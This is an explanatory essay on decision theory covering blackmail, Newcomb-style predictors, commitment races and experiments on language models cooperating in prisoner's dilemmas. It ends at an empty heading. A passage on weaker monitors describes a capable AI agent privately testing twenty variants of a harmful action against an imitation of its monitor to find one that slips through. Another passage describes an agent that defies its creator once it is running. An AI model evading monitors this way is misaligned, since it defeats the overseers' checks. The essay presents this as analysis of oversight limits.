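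In Newcomb's problem, a weak predictor was enough. The table compares the accuracy thresholds for the two problems when the ratio of the larger sum (the opaque prize or the damage) to the smaller sum (the visible prize or the payment) is the same in both.

| Larger sum as a multiple of the smaller | Hit rate needed to one-box | Hit rate needed to refuse blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.833 | 0.6 |
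| 10 | 0.55 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.9990 |
| 100,000 | 0.500005 | 0.99999 |

A one-boxer gives up the small sum for a better chance of the large one, while an agent that refuses blackmail risks the large sum to save the small one. A wider gap between the sums therefore makes one-boxing easier to justify and refusing blackmail harder.

The more a blackmailer demands relative to the damage he threatens, the less accurate his predictions need to be for refusing to be the better policy. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has the source code of an AI agent that trades stocks. He threatens to release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. Refusing is the better policy if he forecasts correctly more than 60% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares use a demand for $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000. Their FDT agent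 refuses if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, because refusing then costs $900 on average. They say that it would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110. The agent would switch to paying at about 0.1%, where the average cost of refusing reaches $1,000.

A single hit rate can hide how often the rival threatens agents that will refuse, which is the error that matters most. Refusing is better when the rival threatens refusers less than p/D times as often as it threatens payers, and in the example p/D is a tenth. Suppose one rival threatens 89% of payers and 1% of refusers, while another threatens 99% of payers and 11% of refusers. If payers and refusers are equally common, both rivals are right 94% of the time, but the agent should refuse the first and pay the second.

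An FDT agent counts only what the rival learns about its procedure. If the rival tracks the procedure with probability q and otherwise makes a demand with probability f, refusing is better when

qp > (1 − q)f(D − p)

If the damage is ten times the payment, q must exceed 0.82 when the rival threatens half the agents it cannot read, but only 0.083 when it threatens 1% of them.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

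*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a case with the same structure and much higher stakes. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to forecast your choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote you a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

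CDT and EDT agents take Right and lose $100. An FDT agent takes Left. It reasons that if its procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

Taking Right corresponds to paying the blackmailer, and taking Left to refusing. Suppose the agent would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which values its life at $10 million. Taking Left is then the better policy when R exceeds 10,000,000/10,000,100, or about 0.99999. MacAskill's predictor is far more accurate than that, so a policy of taking Left costs an average of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, compared with $100 for taking Right. Taking Right would be the better policy only if death were worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

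No agent could learn from experience that a predictor was this accurate. Even to be 95% confident that her error rate was below 1 in 100,000, the agent would need to see about 300,000 forecasts without a mistake. One commenter on MacAskill's essay remarks that you are more likely to be misinformed about the predictor. If the agent's prior beliefs include even a 1 in 50,000 chance that someone would plant the bomb whatever the agent did, FDT recommends Right. An FDT agent would therefore pay the $100 in any realistic version of the case, but MacAskill objects to what FDT recommends when the agent knows that the stipulated error rate is correct.

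### What the simulation sees

This calculation assumes that the simulated agent also sees a bomb and a note. The predictor leaves both for the real agent if the simulated one takes Right, and neither if it takes Left. MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent sees, and another commenter on his essay shows that UDT's recommendation depends on it. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. An agent that sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor has made one of her very rare mistakes, and UDT recommends Right, as CDT and EDT do.

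If the simulation does see a bomb, an agent looking at one may be the simulation. Taking Left saves the real agent $100 if the chooser is simulated, but costs about $10 million if the chooser is real. An unselfish CDT agent would therefore take Left only if the chance of being simulated exceeded 0.99999. In Newcomb's problem, a chance of just over 1 in 1,001 was enough to make such an agent take one box.

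If a CDT agent gives equal weight to every agent it might be, real or simulated, its choice depends on what it expects to do. An agent that expects to take Right should think itself equally likely to be real or simulated, so it takes Right. An agent that expects to take Left should be almost certain that it is the simulation, because the real agent would hardly ever see a bomb, so it takes Left. Either way the agent does what it expected to do, and CDT alone does not determine which expectation it should start with.

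A selfish agent takes Right anyway. The commenter points out that UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". This is a drawback in a theory for people but matters less for AI agents, which need not be selfish.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this, because expected utility isn't needed when nothing is uncertain. An agent that can see the bomb knows that it will die if it takes Left and lose $100 if it takes Right, so FDT violates the principle by recommending Left. Some object that nobody is completely certain of any fact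 about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever it counts as evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same objection to FDT.

Abram Demski replied in comments on the essay that choices should be judged by the probabilities that define the problem. On this view, someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and now calls it a bad bet. Demski added that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. In Bomb, that includes the predictor and her error rate, and an agent that would take Left almost never faces the bomb. Without the predictor, the problem would be a plain choice between death and losing $100, and FDT would recommend Right.

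MacAskill thinks that judging by prior beliefs leads to absurd choices in other cases. If you used to expect that you would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have tasted both and prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees that you should choose hummus, but says that the best policy by your prior beliefs is to choose whichever you turn out to like, since a policy can respond to observations. Disregarding the bomb is best only because the agent's response to a bomb affects whether there is one.

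The gambling comparison is imperfect, though, because the gambler placed his bet before he knew the result and cannot take it back, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take the other box. Demski's reply works only if the predictor forecast the choice the agent is now making, so that if the agent switched to Right, the predictor would have foreseen Right. FDT's defenders make this claim and its critics deny that it is relevant, so the rarity of the situation cannot settle their disagreement.

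In other cases, the loss is common. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone falls into a deep sleep, and that a predictor simulates whether you would painfully cut off your leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. The predictor is 99.9% accurate and wakes you only if it predicts that you would. FDT recommends cutting off the leg. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, so FDT recommends this even if the predictor is only weakly accurate. If losing a leg is a tenth as bad as waking is good, the predictor's accuracy needs to exceed only about 0.53.

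Of 1,000 FDT agents, about 999 would wake and later lose a leg. Of 1,000 CDT agents, about one would wake, and that one would keep both legs. A defender of FDT can point to the 999 or so CDT agents who are still asleep, but can't say that FDT agents almost never lose a leg.

### The comparison with ransomware

The 2026 proposal for pragmatic FDT compares Bomb with ransomware, a program that criminals use to encrypt a company's data until it pays. The extortionist corresponds to the predictor, and encrypting the data corresponds to planting the bomb. The company can pay $100, as the agent does by taking Right, or refuse and lose its data. The only addition is that a refusal harms the extortionist through wasted effort, bad publicity and police attention, so he has a reason to leave a company alone if he expects it to refuse. If he wrongly expects a company to pay, it refuses and loses its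 data. The proposal accepts this loss as part of a policy that does well everywhere else.

Games often have this feature. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. A player who rejects a low offer loses money, but proposers who expect low offers to be rejected make fairer ones.

The comparison gives Bomb's predictor a believable motive. But refusing a ransom seems sensible partly for reasons that MacAskill removes from his case. A real company may face other extortionists, who will learn whether it paid, and even a CDT agent counts that as an effect of paying. The agent in Bomb is the last person in the universe and has no such reason. A company's data may also be worth only a few times the ransom. If so, refusing can be the better policy even when the extortionist is much less accurate than Bomb's predictor.

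### Acts and policies

The critics mostly accept that it can be good to be the kind of agent that refuses to pay blackmailers. Bentham's Bulldog agrees in the case of a blackmailer who demands $100 and threatens to ruin your life, but holds that paying is still rational once the threat has arrived. On this view, decision theory is about which choice is sensible when you make it, and questions about which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI are separate.

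In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz lowers the blackmailer's demand to $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you know you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing sends no useful signal. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, because you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, though, FDT recommends refusing only when the blackmailer's hit rate exceeds 0.999999. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

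Each side can also say that its agents do better. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent both receive the demand, the CDT agent loses $1 and the FDT agent is ruined. But if we also count how often each kind of agent receives a demand, FDT agents lose less on average against a sufficiently accurate blackmailer. Schwarz prefers to ask how well a theory does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He accepts that an engineer would care about the agent's whole lifetime, but notes that which theory does better then depends on the environment, which might contain someone who punishes FDT agents.

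He also argues that FDT's recommendations can depend on events before the agent was born. Suppose you know that having children would make you miserable, and that your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might not exist. You would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent in your position would have no children and be happier.

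MacAskill's "global" version of CDT keeps both verdicts by evaluating acts, characters and rules separately, each by its expected consequences. Paying can then be the right act even though it is best to be the sort of person who refuses. This does not satisfy FDT's defenders, because their theory is also about acts. Levinstein and Soares specify that it tells an agent which act to perform, not which algorithm to have. Demski thinks the separation is awkward for CDT, because a CDT agent that could choose a decision procedure for its future dealings with predictors would often choose FDT over CDT. FDT's critics can accept this and agree with Parfit that it may be rational to become someone who later acts irrationally.

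*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the disputed choices as "cooperating with your past self". This description fits the case of the business whose agent holds confidential files, because a developer can set the agent's policy before any rival predicts its behavior. It fits Bomb less well, because the long-dead predictor may have made her prediction before the agent committed to anything.

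A developer deciding which agent to build can set aside much of the dispute about which acts are rational. If rivals forecast accurately enough, the developer does better by building an agent that refuses. Using FDT is one way to do this, but Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent cares about, for instance by giving it pride or a vengeful streak. In the example with the files, the agent would refuse if it counted giving in as an additional loss of more than $9,000. But a proud agent refuses every rival, including one that makes no forecast, whereas an FDT agent pays when its refusal would not have prevented the threat.

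### Rivals that do not forecast, or forecast badly

Some rivals have no reason to forecast. Let C be what a refused demand costs the rival, and h the probability it gives to being paid. It gains from making the demand when

hp > (1 − h)C

h > C/(C + p)

If C is zero, the rival can send demands to everyone and collect from whoever pays. An agent's policy then has no effect on whether it receives a demand, and refusing only loses money. The researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's example would lose $150 million himself, so he should release the virus only if he thinks the agent is at least 60% likely to pay. A policy of refusing works best against rivals like him, who have a lot to lose and good information about the agent.

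The agent may not know which kind of rival it faces. Suppose that 5% of rivals threaten everyone and the rest forecast with 99% accuracy. If the threatened damage is ten times the payment, refusing is the better policy as long as fewer than about 9% of rivals threaten everyone. An agent that refuses and still receives a demand should think it 84% likely that this rival threatens everyone. But an agent that paid because of this evidence would pay whenever it received a demand, and the forecasting rivals would foresee this and threaten it too. A UDT agent therefore keeps refusing, although it is probably facing a rival that its refusal could never have deterred.

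A rival might also commit to carrying out its threats before the agent has settled on a policy, which can start a race to commit first.

Even a forecasting rival will misjudge some refusers and carry out its threats against them. If 1,000 businesses use agents that refuse and the hit rate is 0.95, about 50 of them will have their files published. The total loss is $500,000, compared with $950,000 if all the agents paid. But publication may also harm customers whose details are in the files. If their losses double the damage to $20,000 per business, the threshold for refusing rises to 0.952, which is above the rival's hit rate, so the agents should pay. An agent that counts only its operator's losses may refuse when the people affected would be better off if it paid.

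### XOR blackmail

In ordinary blackmail, the agent's policy affects whether the threat arrives, and the harm comes only with the threat. In XOR blackmail, the agent's policy does not affect the harm. Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true, a condition logicians call XOR: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The letter explains this rule.

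An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because once the letter has come, paying is evidence that the house is sound and refusing is evidence of termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. The table shows what each policy costs if the predictor is always right.

| Policy | If there are termites | If there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
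| Refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

The agent's policy affects only the circumstances in which the letter arrives. CDT, FDT and UDT agents all refuse to pay at any hit rate, because a policy of paying sometimes loses $1,000 and never reduces the chance of termites. An EDT agent's choice depends on the hit rate, R. If it thought termites were 50% likely before the letter came, it pays when R exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

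The mistake can be expensive. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the target is a stock-trading AI agent that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has the agent's source code applies the same rule to a letter asking for $100 million. If his forecasts are perfect, an EDT agent receives the letter 99.6% of the time and pays, so it loses an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses.

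An EDT agent pays even if it knows that it will, so knowing its own inclinations doesn't help it here as it might in the smoking lesion problem. The agent does better if it chooses a policy before the letter arrives, because nothing in its prior beliefs connects a willingness to pay with termites or scandals.

The case also shows that a high q alone does not give an FDT agent a reason to act. The forecast depends entirely on the homeowner's procedure, but it determines only whether she gets a letter, whereas in Newcomb's problem it determines whether the box contains a million dollars.

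Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and FDT agents refuse for different reasons. Suppose the house has termites, the letter has come, and someone asks each agent what would have happened if it had been going to pay. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen this and sent no letter, while the CDT agent answers that the letter would have come anyway and the predictor would have been wrong.

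## A predictor weaker than the agent it predicts

In the Bomb case, the agent learns the predictor's forecast from a note. A sufficiently powerful agent could calculate the forecast itself and wouldn't need the note. Some UDT agents with this ability win $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 they would win without it.

The AI researcher Gary Drescher formulated a version of Newcomb's problem that decision theorists call "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has too little computing power to run the agent, but it knows the agent's decision theory and computing power and reasons correctly from them. The agent has enough power to run the predictor's entire calculation before choosing.

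### How the stronger agent ends up with $1,000

The problem is easiest to follow in proof-based UDT, an early attempt to formalize the theory, which Soares and Fallenstein describe. The agent goes through a list of possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its policies would lead to each outcome, and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. It doesn't need the dependency graph that FDT requires, because any copies of the agent are part of the environment that the proofs describe.

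*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a formal model that it credits to Vladimir Slepnev. The predictor searches only short proofs but can use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent searches much longer proofs but can use only Peano arithmetic, a weaker set of axioms about whole numbers. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take only that box.

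1. The predictor's search is short enough for the agent to trace all of it, so the agent can prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent soon proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, the best outcome on its list, and takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent finds no proof that any choice yields $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. It then proves that taking both yields $1,000, and takes both.
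4. The predictor can prove all this without running the agent, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
5. The agent traces the predictor's search, learns that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The predictor is never wrong about this agent, so its accuracy is far above the usual one-boxing threshold of 0.5005. But that threshold matters only while the agent can still infer something about the box from its own choice. Once the agent has proved that the box is empty, it expects an empty box whichever choice it makes. UDT's usual remedy of disregarding observations doesn't help, because the agent still relies on what it proves. A one-line program that always takes one box would have received the million.

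The agent also gets the million if the two sides swap abilities. Suppose the predictor can search every proof in Peano arithmetic, while the agent can search only short proofs but may use ZFC. The agent is now too slow to work out the forecast, but it can prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false. From this it quickly proves that the million is in the box exactly when the agent takes one box. It therefore takes one box, and the predictor, which can follow the agent's short search, puts the million there. The swap changes more than speed. The agent that lost before the swap also had no proof that the predictor's axioms were reliable, and someone could defend its two-boxing on that ground.

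### When the agent's calculation can go wrong

A real agent might calculate the forecast only approximately. Let R be the predictor's hit rate and s the probability that the agent's calculation gives the right forecast. Suppose an EDT agent's calculation comes out as "empty", and that errors in it have nothing to do with the agent's choice. The probability that the box is full is then

R(1 − s) / [R(1 − s) + (1 − R)s] if the agent takes one box

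(1 − R)(1 − s) / [(1 − R)(1 − s) + Rs] if it takes both

When R and s are both 0.99, these probabilities are 50% and 0.01%. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing about $1,100, so the agent takes one box even though its calculation came out as "empty". The gap between the probabilities is the same if the calculation comes out as "full". The gap shrinks toward zero as s approaches 1, and the agent switches to two-boxing when it falls below K/M, which is 0.001 at the usual stakes.

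| Predictor's hit rate (R) | Error rate below which the agent's calculation makes it take both |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 830 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 8,900 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10 million |

An agent whose calculation fails once in 50,000 attempts always takes one box and averages $990,000 against a predictor that is right 99% of the time. An agent whose calculation fails only once in 200,000 attempts takes both boxes and averages $11,000 against the same predictor.

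A hit rate therefore describes a predictor and an agent together, and it can change when either improves. The stronger agent in this example is just as predictable as the weaker one, but it now gets a forecast it would rather avoid. An agent that can calculate the forecast could also do the opposite, and a predictor with a fixed method would then be wrong every time.

### Whether the problem is fair

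Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to the agent's choice. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* doubts that Drescher's problem passes this test, since the result seems to depend on the agent's algorithm. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a recent defence of FDT, counts a problem as fair only if the predictor has no information about the agent's decision theory, because for every problem that rewards agents for following FDT, someone can invent a mirror image that rewards them for following CDT.

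Drescher's predictor uses the agent's decision theory, but only to work out what the agent will do. It would fill the box for any agent it could prove would take one box. In a long series of such games, a predictor could learn from past choices alone that agents who calculate the forecast take both boxes. Excluding the case would also be awkward for a theory meant for AI agents, because developers often know a good deal about how those agents decide.

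### Repairs and what they cost

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that the agent choose its policy before it has thought for long. The agent and the predictor both estimate mathematical facts by logical induction, but the predictor has less time. The agent uses its rough early estimates to choose a program, which determines how it acts on the results of its later calculations. If the agent chooses early enough, the predictor can work out the choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses a one-boxing program because it doesn't yet know the prediction and expects this choice to lead the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the agent can do slightly better than always one-boxing by taking one box just over 95% of the time, for an average of almost $1,000,050.

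The essay calls this a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for deciding when to stop. The logical version of counterfactual mugging had the same problem, but here the right time to stop also depends on the predictor. An agent that deals with several predictors must choose its program when it knows least, so that the slowest predictor can follow, and must then keep that program.

The agent might instead decline to calculate the forecast. Slepnev's agent can't do this, since it has no rule for stopping its search or for ignoring a proof it has found. An agent with such a rule would miss whatever it could have learned from the calculation. Suppose some boxes come from people who make no forecast and fill them by tossing a coin. An agent that looked into their methods would discover this and gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. At Newcomb's stakes, an agent that didn't look would lose little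 by missing this gain. With a predictor whose hit rate is 0.99, looking raises the agent's expected winnings only if more than 979 boxes in 980 come from coin-tossers. When the two prizes are closer in value, the agent loses relatively more by not looking, and it has to decide which calculations to avoid before it knows what they would show.

A third option is for the agent to make itself easy to predict. Before the forecast, it can hand its choice to a program so simple that even a weak predictor can check it. The drawback is that a simple program can't adapt, as a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev illustrates. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it predicts people very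 well, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction leaves an agent worse off.

The agent could bind itself to writing 5 whatever the human does. Humans who check the program will write 5 too, but those who don't will still write 9, in which case both players get nothing. If a fraction x of humans check, the agent averages 5x dollars, which beats the $1 it gets by adapting only if more than a fifth of them check.

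### Rivals that predict each other

In the numbers game, the player who fixes his demand without studying the other gets the larger share. When both players notice this, each wants to be the one who commits. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the race that can follow between agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other. Committing first here means committing before learning the other's commitment, regardless of which happens earlier in time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much about its rival.

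The game of chicken shows how this goes wrong. Suppose AI agents from two companies want the same block of computing time. If only one insists, it loses nothing and the other loses $1,000. If both give way, they share the time and lose $500 each. If both insist, each loses $10,000. An agent can commit at the start to insisting, or it can wait to find out whether the other has committed and then choose its best response. If both wait, they agree to share.

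| | The other has committed | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit early | loses $10,000 | loses nothing |
| Wait | loses $1,000 | loses $500 |

Let e be the probability that the other agent has already committed. Committing early is better when

10,000e < 1,000e + 500(1 − e)

e < 1/19

Suppose each agent puts this probability at 3%. Each then expects to lose an average of $300 if it commits and $515 if it waits, so both commit and each loses $10,000. With a little more thought, each would have seen that the other was reasoning the same way, but an agent that stops to think may find that its rival has already committed.

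Accurate prediction doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one agent forecasts the other's stance with hit rate R and then does whatever is best against its forecast. The agent on the receiving end should insist when

10,000(1 − R) < 1,000R + 500(1 − R)

R > 0.905

This is close to the accuracy at which refusing blackmail becomes worthwhile when the damage is ten times the payment. The better forecaster gives way. If each agent believes the other forecasts it this well, both insist, and each again loses $10,000.

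In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different definitions of a fair share, so each mistakes the other's reasonable request for bullying, and years later they end up at war. People rarely get into such fights, partly because they have reputations to protect and can't make themselves keep a rash vow. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that an AI system could make a vow permanent by changing its own code, and that others could verify its vow more easily than a person's. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious.

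Some people expect highly intelligent systems to solve this problem. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto replies that greater intelligence makes a fixed task easier, but that this task gets harder as the players get smarter. An agent that gets better at Go doesn't find it any easier to beat a copy of itself. Better reasoners may find safer ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a larger share. The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and made the narrower claim that the scheme could stop slightly incompatible demands from ending in disaster.

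### Softer commitments

An agent can discourage early commitment by resisting it some of the time. In the example, an agent that meets a committed rival could insist with a probability slightly above 5%. The rival would then lose more than $500 on average by committing, more than it would lose by sharing. This policy costs the agent about $1,450 per committed rival instead of $1,000, and it deters only rivals that foresee it. A mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding would let both agents foresee the clash and withdraw, though they might still compete over who has to withdraw.

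In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose letting an agent revise a commitment when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. Their version of chicken has the same ratio of losses, 10 for a crash and 1 for giving way. Alice moves second, and an ordinary rival predicts her perfectly and gives way if she would insist. But some rivals insist no matter what. If their share is p, Alice loses 10p on average with a policy of insisting and 1 with a policy of giving way, so she should insist only if p is below a tenth.

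Suppose Alice commits to insisting before considering that a rival might be stubborn, and then sees her rival insist. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan, but if she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to stubborn rivals at the start and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If she settles on one half, insisting would have lost her 5 on average, so she gives way.

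An ordinary rival can exploit this. It foresees that insisting will make Alice think of stubborn rivals and give way, so it insists too, and she loses 1 every time. A closed-minded Alice loses only 0.2 on average if 2% of rivals are really stubborn, but 3 if 30% are. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always both follow the best policy by the agent's revised beliefs and protect the agent from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, and accept that rivals will sometimes exploit the agent. But an agent that revises its beliefs this way gives others a reason to behave strangely to influence those beliefs, which can start a new race.

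### Slower developers and weaker monitors

A developer who inspects an AI agent more capable than herself is in much the same position as Drescher's predictor. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a creator who wants an agent that plants flowers. She examines its code and runs it only if she can tell that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An agent that reasons from the fact that it is already running refuses to plant them, just as the CDT traveller refuses to pay after reaching town, so the creator never runs it. Choosing a policy early helps only if the agent chooses before it takes its own existence into account, which is difficult if its basic assumptions or first observations already imply that it exists.

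The developer's record of predicting earlier agents may be a poor guide to how well it can predict a later one. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their AI system will cooperate with them. The 90% figure might not hold for a system that could calculate the programmers' forecasts if they had measured it on an earlier system that couldn't.

A monitor that checks an agent's actions has the same weakness. Suppose it blocks 90% of harmful actions by agents that can't anticipate its verdict. A more capable agent that can imitate the monitor well could privately test 20 versions of a harmful action against its imitation. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the agent has an 88% chance of finding at least one that the monitor would let through.

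## Copies and near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Two copies of one AI agent have the same computing power, so neither can count on simulating the other before it chooses. But each can treat its own choice as a forecast of the other's. Philosophers call this situation the twin prisoner's dilemma. A 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used these payoffs in half of its games:

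| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | −1 |
| Defect | +2 | 0 |

An agent that cooperates loses one point and gives the other agent two. A CDT agent defects, because defecting leaves it one point better off than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Two CDT agents therefore score zero each, while two cooperators score one each.

Let s be the probability that the two choices match, taken as equal for both choices. Conditional on cooperating, an agent expects s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Conditional on defecting, it expects 2(1 − s). Cooperation is better when

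2s − 1 > 2 − 2s

s > 0.75

The threshold is the same as in a version of Newcomb's problem where the visible prize is half as large as the one in the opaque box. In the other half of the Kimi games, a lone defector got 10 points instead of 2, which raises the threshold to 11/12, or about 0.92.

A CDT agent also cooperates at any s if it values the other agent's points at more than half its own, because cooperating gives up one point to hand over two. It might value them that much when both copies work for the same company.

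### Why a high match rate is not enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two copies with the same prompt therefore have the same probability of cooperating, but each samples independently. Suppose both cooperate 90% of the time and know it. Their choices match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is above 0.75. But the other copy is 90% likely to cooperate whichever choice this one makes, so an EDT agent learns nothing about the other copy's choice from its own, and it defects.

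An EDT agent that doesn't know its own p has more reason to cooperate. If it thinks every value of p is equally likely, it should expect its copy to match its choice two thirds of the time, which is still not often enough for it to cooperate. If it is sure that it always makes the same choice but doesn't know which one, s is 1 and it cooperates. If it ran enough tests on itself to learn its p, it would lose its reason to cooperate with its copy.

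An FDT agent chooses the probability p of cooperating that both copies share, as it did when the predictor ran several simulations. Each copy expects 2p − p = p points, so the agent sets p to 1. If a lone defector gets 10 points, each copy expects 9p − 8p² points, which is highest at p = 9/16. The best shared policy is then to cooperate about 56% of the time, which earns each copy about 2.5 points on average, compared with 1 if both always cooperate.

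A record of matching choices does not by itself give an FDT agent a reason to cooperate. The agent compares the two points it would gain from the other's cooperation with the one point it gives up by cooperating, so it cooperates only if the dependence q is above 1/2. Two agents may have made the same choice in 95% of past games because they learned from the same text or because their operators gave them similar instructions. In such cases q can still be zero, as it was when the agents shared only a builder's name, so an FDT agent may defect where an EDT agent would cooperate.

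### Different prompts and different developers

For copies with the same prompt, q is close to 1. If their prompts differ, the published FDT formula treats the two outputs separately, as Dai's first version of UDT does. An agent that chooses a whole policy can choose one that covers both prompts, but it has to work out what the other copy might be reading and whether the difference matters.

Small differences between copies sometimes matter. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told language models how similar another agent's decision-making was to their own before they played a prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemma 4 always cooperated at high similarity. When the researchers stated the percentage difference instead, it cooperated only at 0%. If one copy of Gemma read "90% similar" and another read "10% different", the first would probably cooperate and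 the second defect, although they have the same weights and facts.

Models from different developers share no weights, but they often give the same answers. Kundu and colleagues tested five models from four developers on questions about personality, moral choices, decision theory and expert knowledge. Similarity scores ranged from 62% to 99%, except that agreement was much lower on the expert questions when the researchers simply counted matching answers.

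Matching questionnaire answers show that two models have agreed before, but an FDT agent needs to know how the other model would reach its choice in this game. If two models recognise the dilemma and work through the same calculation, their choices may depend strongly on each other even if the models share no code. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, however, tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker and defected even at a stated similarity of 100%. An FDT agent that cooperated with it because their questionnaire answers matched would lose a point.

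### How models respond to a similarity score

The game in this study has the same structure as the one above, with one point added to every payoff. Nine models each saw similarity scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and made ten decisions at every score. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all of them except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of its decisions, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every level.

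A score of 60%, for example, can be read in more than one way. In their written reasoning, the models most often treated it as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that the other agent would otherwise defect. On that reading, a is 0.6, b is zero, and the threshold is a score of 50%. In a few cases, a model assumed that the other agent would otherwise do the opposite, which makes the score equal to s and puts the threshold at 75%.

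Kundu and colleagues formalized the first reading as the similarity equilibrium. A shared strategy is an equilibrium if no player would gain by switching when each other player makes the same switch with a given probability. When that probability is 0, this is the standard Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. When it is 1, an equilibrium is the best strategy the players could all share. In this dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when the probability is above one half. Some other games have no equilibrium at intermediate probabilities.

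The models responded to the stakes much as this theory predicts. When the researchers raised the benefit of the other agent's cooperation from two points to five, the calculated threshold fell to 20%. In this game and another with an even larger benefit, three of the five retested models almost always cooperated once the score reached a certain level, which ranged from 10% to 30%.

The models were much worse at judging whether a score was informative. In one condition, the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma mostly disregarded the score, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when it was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A rival could exploit such models by inventing a high score and then defecting.

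When the models played each other using their measured scores, they recovered about 73% of the possible gain from cooperation if the scores were based on agreement on moral questions, and about 2% if they were based on agreement on expert questions. The study mostly used cheaper models with little reasoning effort. At high effort, Gemini 3 Flash switched much more abruptly, close to the calculated 50%.

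### Cooperation on a noisy signal

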